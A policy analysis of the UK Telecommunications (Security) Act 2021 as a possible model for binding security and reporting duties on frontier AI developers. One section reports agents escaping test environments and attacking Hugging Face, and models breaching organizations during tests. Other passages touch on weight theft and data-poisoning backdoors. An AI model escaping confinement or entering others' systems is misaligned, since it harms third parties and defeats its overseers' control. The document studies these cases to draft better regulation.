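# The UK Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as a model for binding security duties on AI developers

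## What the Act is and why it was passed

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 ("the Act") is a UK law that requires companies providing public phone and internet networks or services ("telecoms providers") to protect those networks and services against attack, failure and leaks. It also lets ministers restrict or ban the use of equipment from suppliers they regard as a danger to national security. Most of its text amends the Communications Act 2003, adding sections 105A to 105Z29. Ofcom, the independent communications regulator, supervises the telecoms providers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets the policy, a role it took over from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical advice.

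The Act received Royal Assent on 17 November 2021, and its security duties took effect on 1 October 2022. It may also offer a pattern for the small group of companies that train the most capable AI models, another industry that foreign states have reason to penetrate.

### Networks, suppliers and foreign states

A mobile network has a core and an access network. The core checks who each user is and routes calls and data. The access network is the masts and radio equipment that connect handsets to the rest of the network. Cables, switches and routers carry traffic between the two, and other software systems handle billing, customer accounts and network monitoring. Fixed broadband has the same structure, except that a line to the house replaces the radio link.

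In its analysis for DCMS's *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019), the NCSC rated the sensitivity of the central control functions "critical", the access network "high" and most transport equipment only "moderate", since a device that sends data down a fibre does not read it. In 5G the core increasingly runs as software on shared, general-purpose computers. The platform underneath that software then becomes the network's most important control point, and the NCSC considered its security paramount.

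Telecoms providers buy this equipment from a handful of suppliers. Huawei of China, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland dominated access networks when DCMS looked at the market. DCMS estimated Huawei's share of the UK's 4G access market at about 35% and of full-fibre access at about 45%. Suppliers often keep remote administrative access to the networks they have equipped so their engineers can maintain them. The NCSC rated the risk of disruption or data loss through that access as "high". It rated the better-known risk of a hidden backdoor in the equipment as "moderate", partly because attackers have easier ways in and partly because the UK already had special checks on Huawei's products.

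A state threat is espionage, theft, sabotage or interference by a foreign government or on its behalf. Telecoms networks are attractive targets because a single intrusion can yield data on a very large number of people, and because other essential services stop working when the network does. By 2019 the UK government had publicly blamed Russia, China, North Korea and Iranian actors for malicious cyber activity. According to DCMS, the NCSC announced in November 2017 that it had seen Russian attacks on UK telecoms networks, which contained no Russian equipment. This matters for the shape of the Act because a ban on suspect suppliers would not have stopped the attackers, who exploited weaknesses in how the operators had put their networks together.

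The threat has continued since then. In a statement to Parliament in June 2026, the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) cited Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that had targeted more than 80 countries, as a reason to tighten the guidance that telecoms providers follow.

### The rules of 2011 and the 2019 review

Telecoms providers had legal security duties before the Act. In 2011 the government amended the Communications Act 2003 to implement an EU directive, requiring providers to take measures to protect the security and resilience of their networks. Ofcom could audit them and issued non-binding guidance. Providers also had to notify Ofcom of incidents. Ofcom's *General policy on ensuring compliance with security duties* shows that in practice this meant outages, which would not include a spy copying traffic without breaking anything. The Act extended reporting to intrusions that have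 not yet disrupted anything but leave someone in a position to do so.

The penalties were small too. Ofcom could fine a provider at most £2 million for failing in its security duty, while the same statute allowed fines of up to 10% of turnover for breaches of ordinary regulatory conditions. For a provider with a turnover of £1 billion, that second limit was £100 million.

DCMS began the Telecoms Supply Chain Review in October 2018, as operators prepared to build 5G. The Secretary of State, Jeremy Wright, presented the results to the Commons on 22 July 2019. In the record kept by Parallel Parliament (2019), a website that republishes debates, his first concern was that existing arrangements might have achieved good commercial outcomes but had given companies no incentive to manage cyber risk. DCMS described this as a "market failure" and gave four causes:

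- Nobody had told the industry clearly enough what standard of security to meet.
- Companies did not bear the full cost of a security failure, because part of it fell on the government.
- Customers chose their provider on price and quality and placed little value on security, so an operator that spent more on it won no business by doing so.
- Security terms in contracts with suppliers were hard to write, monitor and enforce.

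DCMS added that operators bargained hard on price and played equipment suppliers off against one another, which made the third cause worse. A supplier under that pressure tends to cut things a buyer cannot easily see, including security.

DCMS based its case on structured interviews with operators and suppliers, an economic study by the consultancy KPMG and the NCSC's technical assessment. The NCSC judged from security tests and past incidents that the sector's general protections were "at best only moderately effective", though DCMS conceded that the underlying evidence was "by no means comprehensive". DCMS also pointed out that system failures accounted for 90% of the significant incidents reported to Ofcom in 2018. That figure suggests careless engineering more than hostile states, and it does not count unnoticed intrusions. The argument about incentives is the stronger part of the case,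 because it does not depend on counting incidents. An operator may never discover that its network is leaking to a foreign intelligence service, and may lose no customers and pay no compensation as a result of the leak.

DCMS proposed a remedy in two phases. At first, operators would follow new security requirements voluntarily, on the understanding that these would become law. Legislation would then make the requirements enforceable, raise fines and give ministers a power of last resort over suppliers. DCMS also thought the UK was unusually well placed to do this because it met the preconditions: a regulatory framework that the government could strengthen, an expert agency in the NCSC, operators with the money and skill to comply, and networks large enough for technical safeguards to work.

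### How the Act is built

Parliament fixed the broad obligation in statute and left ministers and officials to fill in the detail. The power over suppliers is separate from these rules.

| Part of the model | What it does | Who controls it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty in the statute | Requires providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures against security failures and their effects | Parliament | 1 October 2022 |
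| Security Measures Regulations | Turn the duty into specified legal requirements | Secretary of State | 1 October 2022 |
| Code of Practice | Guides providers with a turnover of £50 million or more on how to comply | Secretary of State, after consultation and a 40-day period in which Parliament can object | 1 December 2022 |
| Supervision | Information demands, tests, inspections and fines of up to 10% of turnover | Ofcom | 1 October 2022 |
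| Vendor powers | Restrict or forbid the use of a named supplier's products | Secretary of State | 17 November 2021 |

A provider that breaches the duty or the regulations breaks the law, but one that departs from the Code does not necessarily do so, according to DCMS's *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021). Ofcom can still order a provider that departs from the Code to explain why, and both Ofcom and the courts must take the Code into account where it is relevant. In practice, a provider can achieve the same result another way if it is prepared to defend its choice.

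The burden also varies with size. The general duty covers every telecoms provider, but the regulations exempt the very smallest firms, and the Code leaves out those with turnover below £50 million. According to Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y*, Ofcom focuses its supervision on providers above that line but can still investigate smaller ones.

One advantage of the arrangement is that the lower layers can change without a new Act. When DSIT laid a revised Code before Parliament in June 2026, Narayan explained that it added guidance on public cloud services, automation and the interfaces through which programs exchange data. None of this required a change to the wording of the general duty.

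The Act includes vendor powers because, in the government's view, good engineering cannot remove some risks. A provider can segment its network and monitor it closely and still depend on a supplier that may receive orders from its home government. Under the Act, the Secretary of State can name such a supplier in a designation notice and then issue a designated vendor direction, which orders telecoms providers to limit, stop or remove their use of its products. Both steps require a national security justification. Ofcom leads on the rest of the regime but has a much smaller role here. According to an Ofcom presentation on the regime, it monitors compliance and reports the facts when the Secretary of State directs it to. The Secretary of State decides on any penalty.

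The Act's vendor powers and security duties also took effect at different times. The vendor powers came into force on the day of Royal Assent, because ministers had announced in 2020 that Huawei equipment must leave 5G networks by the end of 2027 but had no binding power to enforce this. The power to write regulations began the same day, so officials could prepare the detail before anyone had to comply. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 (Commencement) Regulations 2022* brought the duties and Ofcom's new powers into force on 1 October 2022. Some summaries, such as *What is the Telecoms Security Act 2021 (TSA)?* by the technology trade body techUK, give the October date for the whole Act, but the vendor powers began nearly a year earlier.

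More than three years passed between the review's publication and the first enforceable duty. According to the ITPro article *UK's reliance on two 5G providers a "security risk"*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee complained that the government had legislated on 5G so slowly that removing Huawei left the country with two suppliers, and it urged ministers to act earlier on emerging technologies.

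### Frontier AI developers and the open question

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks across many subjects. Its most valuable possession is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training takes enormous computing power, but the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's knowledge or permission.

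In *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, a student policy proposal, Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies argued that developers' security was strong by the standards of the software industry but too weak to hold off a persistent attacker with a state's resources. A thief who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's safeguards. Costafreda-Fu, introducing the proposal in a forum post, added that someone who holds the weights can remove the safety training quickly and cheaply, and cited an experiment on Meta's Llama 2. Meta had released those weights publicly, so the experiment is good evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen model but no evidence of how easily someone could steal one. A state might also prefer to sabotage a rival's model or research rather than copy it.

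AI resembles telecoms fairly closely on the point that DCMS cared about most. If a foreign state steals a model and uses it for cyber attacks, much of the harm falls on people other than the developer, just as the harm from a tapped network falls on people other than the operator. But the parallel is weakened because model weights are the developer's own chief asset, so it has a commercial reason to guard them that a phone company lacks when protecting other people's conversations. It is much less clear whether that reason is strong enough for a developer to pay for defences against a state, as opposed to an ordinary criminal or a competitor.

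Could the same layers of a general duty, regulations, a code, a regulator with inspection powers, and a reserve ministerial power bind frontier AI developers? Some of the preconditions that DCMS listed in 2019 are in place, since the UK has the NCSC and the largest developers clearly have money and skill. But the UK has no AI regulator whose powers it could simply strengthen. The AI Security Institute, the DSIT body that tests frontier models, has no enforcement role.

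No published proposal appears to name the Act as a template for AI, and the government has not announced any plan to copy it, so the comparison is an analysis of what might work. The last Conservative government made a case for "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable models in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and two years later Ritchie was still calling on a Labour government to deliver it in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that, as of August 2026, Britain had announced no mandatory testing of models before release, and that Narayan had told Parliament only that legislation could eventually form part of the approach.

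Another proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems. An amendment described by TechRound would require data centre operators to be able to obey government shutdown orders. Like the Act, it would subject infrastructure operators to ministerial orders, but its purpose is to stop a dangerous system rather than keep out a foreign state.

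The nearest parallel comes from Australia. In April 2026 the charity Good Ancestors responded to a government consultation on the country's critical infrastructure law with *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026). It backed a proposed power to restrict high-risk vendors across a whole sector, and wanted ministers to be able to use it against AI products. The charity argued that energy, water, communications and transport systems might all come to use the same model, so a compromised model, or a developer subject to hostile foreign laws, would endanger all of them. It also argued that ministers would struggle to show that a given model was dangerous unless developers had to disclose information and report incidents, because AI models, unlike telecoms equipment, have no specifications that a buyer can test them against.

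Good Ancestors' submission, which does not mention the UK Act, treats the AI developer as a supplier that others may need protection from, like Huawei. The student proposal treats the developer as a company that must defend itself, like BT or Vodafone. The Act has separate rules for each role, and a single AI company could fall under both.

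## The security duty and the meaning of "security compromise"

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* begins its security duties with section 105A, which requires telecoms providers to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to identify the risks of a security compromise, reduce them, and prepare for any compromise that still occurs. For example, the Explanatory Notes to the Act say that a provider might identify risks by carrying out a risk assessment, and reduce them by separating its most sensitive controls from the rest of the network. It might prepare for a compromise by keeping copies of the information its critical functions depend on and monitoring for abnormal activity.

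The duty is to take precautions, so a provider that takes none breaks the law even if nobody attacks it, and one that suffers a breach despite sensible precautions may still have complied. In November 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Daisy Communications (O2 Business) over missing security compromise assessments (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments*). The alleged failure appears to be in identifying risks, and if so, Ofcom would not have to prove that anyone had broken in.

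Section 105A does not list factors for judging what is proportionate, but Ofcom expects the answer to vary with the size of the provider. When Virgin Media O2 argued that Ofcom should sort providers by risk and not by revenue, Ofcom replied that turnover is a reasonable proxy for risk, because a compromise at a large provider endangers more of the country's infrastructure. Turnover is a tolerable proxy for phone companies but would work badly for AI developers, since the harm a stolen model can do depends on the model's abilities and hardly at all on its developer's sales.

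Keeping spare copies, one of the examples in the Explanatory Notes, makes a network more resilient, but each extra copy of a model's weights is another that could be stolen. An AI developer would therefore have to trade resilience against secrecy far more often than a telecoms provider does.

### The seven limbs of the definition

Section 105A defines "security compromise" in seven parts. The table puts each part into plain words, then shows how it reads with "model" in place of "network or service" and "developer" in place of "provider".

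| Limb | For a telecoms provider | For a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Anything that harms the availability, performance or functionality of the network | Anything that makes the model unavailable, slower or less able to do its work |
| (b) | Unauthorised access, interference or exploitation, and anything that makes these possible | The same, applied to the model |
| (c) | Loss of confidentiality of the signals the network carries | Exposure of what users type and what the model answers |
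| (d) | Loss of those signals, or alteration by accident or without the provider's permission | Loss or alteration of prompts and answers |
| (e) | Exposure of any electronically stored data, in connection with the network | Exposure of stored data in connection with the model, including weights, training code and research records |
| (f) | Loss of stored data, or alteration by accident or without the holder's permission | Loss or alteration of weights, training data or research records |
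| (g) | Anything that causes a compromise of another public network or service | Anything that causes a compromise of another model |

Most limbs of the definition can be met without an attacker. A power failure or a botched software update is a security compromise under limb (a) if it brings the network down. Limb (b) includes anything that enables unauthorised access, so a badly configured server is a compromise even before anyone has used it to get in. "Exploitation" also covers misuse of functions that work as designed, and the Explanatory Notes give espionage through a communications service as an example.

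The definition excludes conduct that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and several other statutes require or authorise. It also excludes assistance with a warrant or to a police officer, and a catch-all adds any other legislation that serves national security or the prevention and detection of crime. Without these exceptions, a police wiretap would count as a security compromise because it breaches the confidentiality of a call, and a provider would have a duty to guard against the same interception that a warrant obliged it to assist. According to the Explanatory Notes, the exclusions are meant to leave the lawful work of police and intelligence services undisturbed. A provider would still have to guard against a foreign spy hijacking its interception equipment, because the spy would have no such legal authority.

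If Parliament copied the exclusion into an AI law, a developer would have no duty to prevent or report a British agency obtaining its model under a warrant. The exclusion would apparently not cover a foreign government's demand under its own law. Whether access under such a demand was a compromise would depend on whether legally compelled access is "unauthorised", which the Act does not settle. Tests by the AI Security Institute would need no exclusion if the developer had agreed to them.

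### Responding, warning and reporting

Section 105C applies once a compromise has occurred. The provider must take appropriate and proportionate measures to prevent adverse effects "on the network or service or otherwise", so this duty includes harm to outsiders. The duty to remedy or mitigate covers only damage to the network or service itself.

If a model's weights were stolen, the duty to prevent harm elsewhere would matter most, but the developer would struggle to fulfil it. A phone company can end a leak by shutting the intruder out, whereas a developer cannot recall stolen weights. It could cancel the credentials that the thief used, tell the government what the model can do, and help likely targets prepare. These steps would limit the damage but not undo it, so most of the useful work against theft has to happen earlier, under section 105A.

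Section 105J requires a provider facing a significant risk of a security compromise to take reasonable steps to tell the users who may be adversely affected what the risk is, what they can do and whom to contact. BT, Openreach and Sky told Ofcom that such warnings were disproportionate and raised security concerns of their own. Virgin Media O2 objected to guidance that providers should contact customers directly when switching to a competitor was the customers' only protection. Ofcom kept the guidance, reasoning that the prospect of reputational damage gives providers an incentive to avoid that situation.

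A duty to warn users would suit a case where someone had tampered with an AI model, since customers could stop relying on it. It would be close to useless after a theft, because the people at risk would be the thief's future victims, many of whom might never have used the model.

Section 105K requires the provider to inform Ofcom "as soon as reasonably practicable" of two kinds of security compromise. The first is any compromise that has a significant effect on the operation of the network or service. The second is unauthorised access, interference or exploitation that puts a person in a position to cause a further compromise that would have such an effect. In both cases, significance depends on the length of the disruption, the number of users affected, the size and location of the area, and how far the disruption affects what users do.

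The wording of the disruption trigger comes from the older reporting duty in *Requirement to notify OFCOM of security breach* (2020), which covered breaches with a "significant impact on the operation" of a network.

Ofcom set numerical thresholds for these factors in its *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*, issued in December 2022. A fixed-line provider should report a loss of retail service that lasts eight hours and affects 10,000 customers, or a quarter of its customers if that is fewer. If the loss affects 100,000 customers, one hour is enough. In urgent cases, Ofcom usually expects a first notification within three hours of the provider becoming aware of the problem, and a full report within 72 hours. One test of urgency is whether the number of users multiplied by the hours of lost service reaches 3 million. Ofcom's *Proposals to update our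 General Statement of Policy under section 105Y* (2026) would halve this threshold to 1.5 million. The consultation closed on 4 August.

BT, Vodafone and several other operators told Ofcom that outage thresholds were the wrong test for cyber attacks. Ofcom responded with a list of incidents that it would normally expect providers to report, including ransomware, malicious insiders and attacks through a supplier. It also said that a provider must report a data breach only if the breach meets the criteria in section 105K. The examples help providers recognise a reportable attack, but they cannot remove the statutory requirement of a significant effect on the operation of the network or service.

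### Five cases under the rewritten definition

If a state copies a model's weights, the theft clearly falls within limbs (b) and (e), as unauthorised access and as exposure of stored data. But "model" is harder to define than "network", because a network is a single thing in known places and a model can exist as any number of identical copies. If "model" means only the copies the developer holds, a thief who runs a stolen copy on its own computers is not exploiting "the model". If it means every copy, the developer has a duty to secure copies it cannot reach. The drafters of an AI law would probably want the narrow meaning for the duty to protect, and would have to state separately that section 105C covers the harm done with a stolen copy.

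**An insider leaks training methods.** Limb (e) covers an employee who sends internal documents to a competitor or a foreign government. It less clearly covers an employee who explains a technique from memory, even if the same information is in the developer's files. It is doubtful that limb (b) applies, because the employee had permission to see the material. Limb (e) also requires a connection with the model, and a method for training next year's model may relate to nothing that exists yet, although a rival state might value it more than last year's weights. A telecoms provider's research laboratory raises no similar problem, since the Act exists to protect the network.

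A rival can send a developer's model a large number of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. The weights never leave the developer. The best argument for calling this a security compromise is that "exploitation" has a broad meaning, which includes unauthorised uses of a working service. However, the rival may hold an ordinary paid account, and its use may be unauthorised only because of a clause in the terms of service. The developer would then decide by contract what counts as a security compromise in law. And since limb (b) includes anything that enables exploitation, offering a model to the public at all would arguably be a compromise. The proportionality test would stop a regulator from acting on that reading, but a good definition would not depend on such restraint.

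**Someone tampers with the weights or the training data.** Altering the weights inside the developer's systems falls under limbs (a), (b) and (f). Tampering with training data is harder to classify, because developers collect much of it from websites they do not own. If a hostile state plants misleading text on its own pages for developers to collect, limb (f) does not apply, because the holder of the data has consented to the alteration. Limb (a) could still cover the effect on the finished model if someone notices it, but a well-made backdoor leaves the model behaving normally until it meets a particular phrase.

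**The developer's own agents break out of a test environment.** An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, put the number of agents involved at about 700 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models the same month, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

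The definition fits these incidents worst, because the model was the source of the attack and not its target. Nobody had gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's model, and it had lost none of its functionality. The closest match is limb (g), which covers anything that causes a compromise elsewhere and requires no outside attacker. But in the rewritten version, "elsewhere" means another model. An attack on a platform that hosts models might qualify, but one on a hospital or a bank would not. Limb (g) should instead cover any computer system that belongs to someone else.

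### Why a theft could go unreported

If Parliament applied section 105K to AI developers and changed only the terminology, the reporting priorities would be strange. A developer would have to tell the regulator if its chatbot went down for a working day. But if a foreign intelligence service copied the model's weights, the disruption trigger would not apply, because the chatbot would keep working as normal.

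| Case | Disruption trigger | Pre-positioning trigger |
|---|---|---|
| State copies the weights | No: the model runs as before | Only if the intruder could also have damaged the live model |
| Insider leaks training methods | No | Probably not: the trigger covers limb (b) only, and the leak falls under limb (e) |
| Rival trains on outputs | No | No |
| Tampering with weights or data | Only once many users feel the effects | Yes, if the hidden change could later cause serious disruption |
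| Developer's agents break out | No, unless the developer shuts the model down in response | Doubtful: an agent is not a "person", and the harm falls on other systems |

Ofcom reads the pre-positioning trigger broadly, which matters for stolen weights. Under the 2026 draft, a provider must report any event that puts someone in a position to cause a significant further compromise, "however briefly", even if several layers of defence still protect against serious harm. The draft's example is Salt Typhoon's initial access to telecoms networks. An intruder who has reached the place where a developer stores its weights has usually gained high-level access and could have used it to delete or corrupt files, so on Ofcom's reading the developer would often have to report the intrusion.

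That helps, but it does not cover some of the thefts that matter most. A thief might have permission only to read files, or might take the weights from a backup or a contractor's computers with no connection to the live service. The model might also be unreleased. It would then have no customers, and nobody could measure a disruption to its operation in users or hours, even if it were the developer's most capable model. If the thief later used the copy to attack hospitals or power companies, that would not be a further compromise of the developer's model.

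Even where the reporting trigger applied, the developer would have to explain how the intruder might have interrupted the service, whereas the government would want to know what the stolen model can do and who now has it.

### A reporting trigger for AI developers

In plain words, a better trigger might read as follows. A developer must tell the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable once it has good reason to suspect that:

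1. someone without permission has copied a model's weights, or has had access that would have allowed it;
2. someone has taken or disclosed unpublished research that would substantially help others to build a model of similar capability;
3. someone has altered weights, training data or training code without permission, even if the model seems to behave normally;
4. an AI system under the developer's control has escaped the environment in which the developer confined it, or has entered another party's systems without permission.

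The duty would apply whether or not the model's operation had suffered.

The list omits distillation because developers may find it hard to tell from ordinary heavy use, and urgent reports on every suspicious account would make the other urgent reports easy to miss. Ofcom already lets providers report minor outages in monthly batches, and a similar arrangement would suit suspected distillation.

The trigger also needs a test of seriousness to replace lost hours of service, and the Act contains a suitable one. Under section 105L, Ofcom must inform the Secretary of State of a compromise that could result in a serious threat to public safety, public health or national security. This test concerns consequences for the outside world, which are what matter when someone steals a model. At present it applies only when Ofcom knows about the risk or the compromise. Including it in the developer's own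 reporting duty would remove much of the misfit with little new drafting.

Vodafone objected that reporting pre-positioning would produce too many reports. The suggested trigger invites the same complaint, since its first item would cover a misconfigured folder that no outsider ever opened. Ofcom replied to Vodafone that the statute left no choice. A better answer for AI is that very few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could read every report. Copying a file may also leave so little trace that a developer who waited for proof might never report anything.

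KCOM, the Hull-based telecoms company, argued that a duty to tell Ofcom about matters a company had shared with the NCSC or GCHQ would have "a chilling effect" on the sharing. AI developers might likewise become more guarded with the AI Security Institute if they expected each conversation to trigger a legal deadline. The drafters should therefore exclude near misses and blocked attempts from the reporting duty, because voluntary openness about them is more useful than a formal report.

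No trigger helps if the developer does not know what has happened. In the July attack, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty triggered by suspicion might have had no effect during those four days. The monitoring that the Explanatory Notes describe under section 105A would therefore have to cover the developer's own agents as well as outside intruders.

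## Which companies are bound, and whether UK law could reach AI developers

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* imposes its duties to prevent, handle and report security compromises only on providers of public electronic communications networks or services. A similar law for AI would need an equally workable definition of AI developers and a way to enforce the law against companies that mostly have their headquarters in the United States.

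### Who counts as a telecoms provider

The definitions come from the UK's *Communications Act 2003*. A network is a system for carrying signals by electrical, magnetic or electromagnetic energy, together with the equipment, software and stored data used to carry them. A service gives access to the internet, connects people through telephone numbers, or mainly carries signals. A network is "public" if its purpose is "wholly or mainly" to make such services available to members of the public, as quoted in guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The security duties therefore apply to a broadband company but not to a bank's internal network.

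When one company hires another to run a network under its direction, the 2003 Act treats the first company as the provider. Contractors and equipment suppliers have no duties of their own under the regime, as Ofcom (2026) explained in its second annual security report. The provider has to manage the risks they bring.

The Code of Practice sorts providers into tiers by turnover, and the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) keeps the 2022 thresholds. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected the revision to take effect around mid-July unless either House of Parliament objected (*Regulatory Outlook*, 2026).

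| Tier | Relevant turnover | Providers at 30 September 2025 | What the tier must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 billion or more | 7 | Comply with the Act and regulations, and follow the Code to its earliest deadlines |
| 2 | £50 million up to £1 billion | 31 | The same, with longer to adopt some measures |
| 3 | Below £50 million, but larger than a micro-entity | No published count | Comply with the Act and regulations; following the Code is optional |
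| Micro-entities | The very smallest firms | No published count | Comply with the general duties in the Act |

"Relevant turnover" means income from telecoms activities carried out wholly or partly in the UK, after deducting rebates and sales taxes. A foreign group with large sales elsewhere and a small British phone business therefore counts as a small provider. Tier changes also lag behind turnover, because the 2022/23 cycle used turnover from 2020 and a provider changes tier only after two years outside its old range. Under these rules, a company that passed £50 million in 2026 and kept growing would not enter Tier 2 until the 2029/30 cycle.

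That delay does little harm among phone companies, which rarely change size quickly. In the year to September 2025, three providers moved up into Tier 2 and one dropped out. An AI company can advance much further in three years. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it was competing with the leading developers.

Ofcom applies the tiers with some flexibility. It says in its draft policy that it may supervise a Tier 3 provider that delivers a key service, or one of growing importance. The Code gives no extra time to a company that enters a tier after some deadlines have passed, so Ofcom spreads its questions to such companies over several years.

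Parliament had little trouble defining which companies the Act covers. The legal category had existed since 2003, and Ofcom already collected turnover figures from the same companies to set its annual fees. Telecoms providers are hard to hide because they sell to the public. Most of a network also has to be near its customers, so a provider serving the UK needs most of its network there.

The Code's measures also cover parts of the operational UK network hosted abroad. Ofcom can enforce them without authority over the foreign host because the provider has masts, cables and customers in Britain and is responsible for the whole network.

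An AI developer falls outside all these definitions. A chatbot's answers travel over somebody else's network, and its main feature is writing those answers rather than carrying signals. The 2003 Act also excludes content services, which supply material for networks to carry, and a chatbot looks much like one. The closest overlap comes when a telecoms provider uses a model to route its traffic. The model is then part of the network, because it is software that helps to carry signals, but the telecoms provider has the duty to secure it. Parliament would need a new definition to cover AI developers, because broadening the meaning of "network" would not be enough.

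### Defining a frontier AI developer

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have already had to decide which AI developers or models to cover. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines measures of computing power and revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, does the same. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, instead relies on tests of what a model can do.

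| Law | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computing power used in training | 10^25 operations |
| California and Illinois | Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations |
| California and Illinois, heavier duties | Annual revenue, including affiliated companies | More than $500 million |
| US executive order | Performance on a classified test of cyber abilities | Set by the government; the director of the National Security Agency decides |

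**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while producing a model. Its main advantage is that developers plan large training runs well ahead, so they can know before starting whether the law will apply. California's definition covers anyone who "intends to use" enough computing power. This suits a security law, because the weights need protection from the moment they exist. California and Illinois also count later training of the same model. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on further training, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

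A developer could avoid the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Neither state's definition mentions the computing power that went into the larger model. If the same company made both models, the law already covers it. But a rival that distilled the larger model might stay below the threshold with a model that is nearly as capable.

The threshold also goes out of date, because developers learn to get the same results with less training computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed for a given level of ability halve every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 two years later. The state laws would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as useful to a thief.

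At the same time, more models cross the threshold as companies' budgets grow. Crowell & Moring's law firm briefing, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These figures count models, and one developer may have several, but Ofcom's programme of close supervision covers only 38 telecoms providers. A fixed threshold could leave a regulator spending much of its effort on models that are no longer near the frontier.

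The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it already covers more models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate models below it, so the exact number matters less.

Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to which ones hold a model worth stealing. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a very capable model and owe only the lighter duties in California, where the duty to publish how it secures unreleased weights applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A large group could not avoid that duty by setting up a separate research company, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together. The law uses revenue from the previous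 calendar year, so there is also a delay before a company that crosses the threshold owes the duty, though a shorter one than in the telecoms tiers.

The $500 million figure is also partly the result of bargaining. Legislators raised it from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Using the telecoms definition of turnover in a UK law would add a further problem. That definition counts only business linked to the UK, so a developer with hundreds of researchers in London and few British customers would count as small.

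**Tested capability** comes closest to measuring the harm a thief could do with a stolen model. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and its weights may have spent weeks on a poorly protected server by the time the results arrive. A developer could also get a low score by trying less hard than an attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. The American test covers only cyber skills, so a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might not qualify.

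A classified threshold is also a problem because, as the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out, it gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. The US framework is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the result can decline to take part. A UK law that imposed fines would need a test that companies could see.

**Naming firms one by one** avoids most of these problems, and the Act already does this to suppliers through designation notices. The Secretary of State could name a laboratory with no revenue, or one whose research a foreign state wanted more than its current model weights. A company could not escape the duties by training just below a threshold. However, ministers might hesitate to name a company whose investment they wanted, a new laboratory would go unregulated until somebody noticed it, and a list made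 up almost entirely of American companies would look aimed at America.

Combining a compute threshold with designation by name would probably work best. The law could require developers to notify the regulator before starting a run above a published compute threshold. The Secretary of State could then impose the full duties on named developers, using published criteria and advice from the AI Security Institute and the NCSC. The notification requirement has a precedent in the Communications Act, which lets Ofcom require certain providers to register before they begin. However, the maximum fine for ignoring that requirement is £10,000, plus up to £100 a day in some cases, which would be negligible for an AI developer.

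Someone would have to keep the threshold up to date. An earlier version of California's bill let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill. The state's Department of Technology will now make yearly recommendations, which only the legislature can act on. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. Britain could take a middle course by using the procedure in the 2003 Act, which lets ministers raise the £10,000 maximum by order once both Houses have approved a draft. Ministers could then change a compute threshold without a new Act, but only with Parliament's approval.

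### How this applies to particular companies

Google DeepMind would be the easiest developer to bind. It has its headquarters in London, would almost certainly qualify under any of these definitions, and has offices that inspectors could visit. But it would be hard to decide which company is the developer. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent, and a training run might involve British researchers, American engineers and data centres in several countries. If Parliament copied the telecoms rule that the provider is whoever directs the work, the duty might fall on the American parent, which is harder to fine. If the duty fell only on the British subsidiary, the group could argue that the subsidiary does not control the servers. The law would have to bind every company in the group that helps to train the model or can access its weights, and base the fine on the group's turnover.

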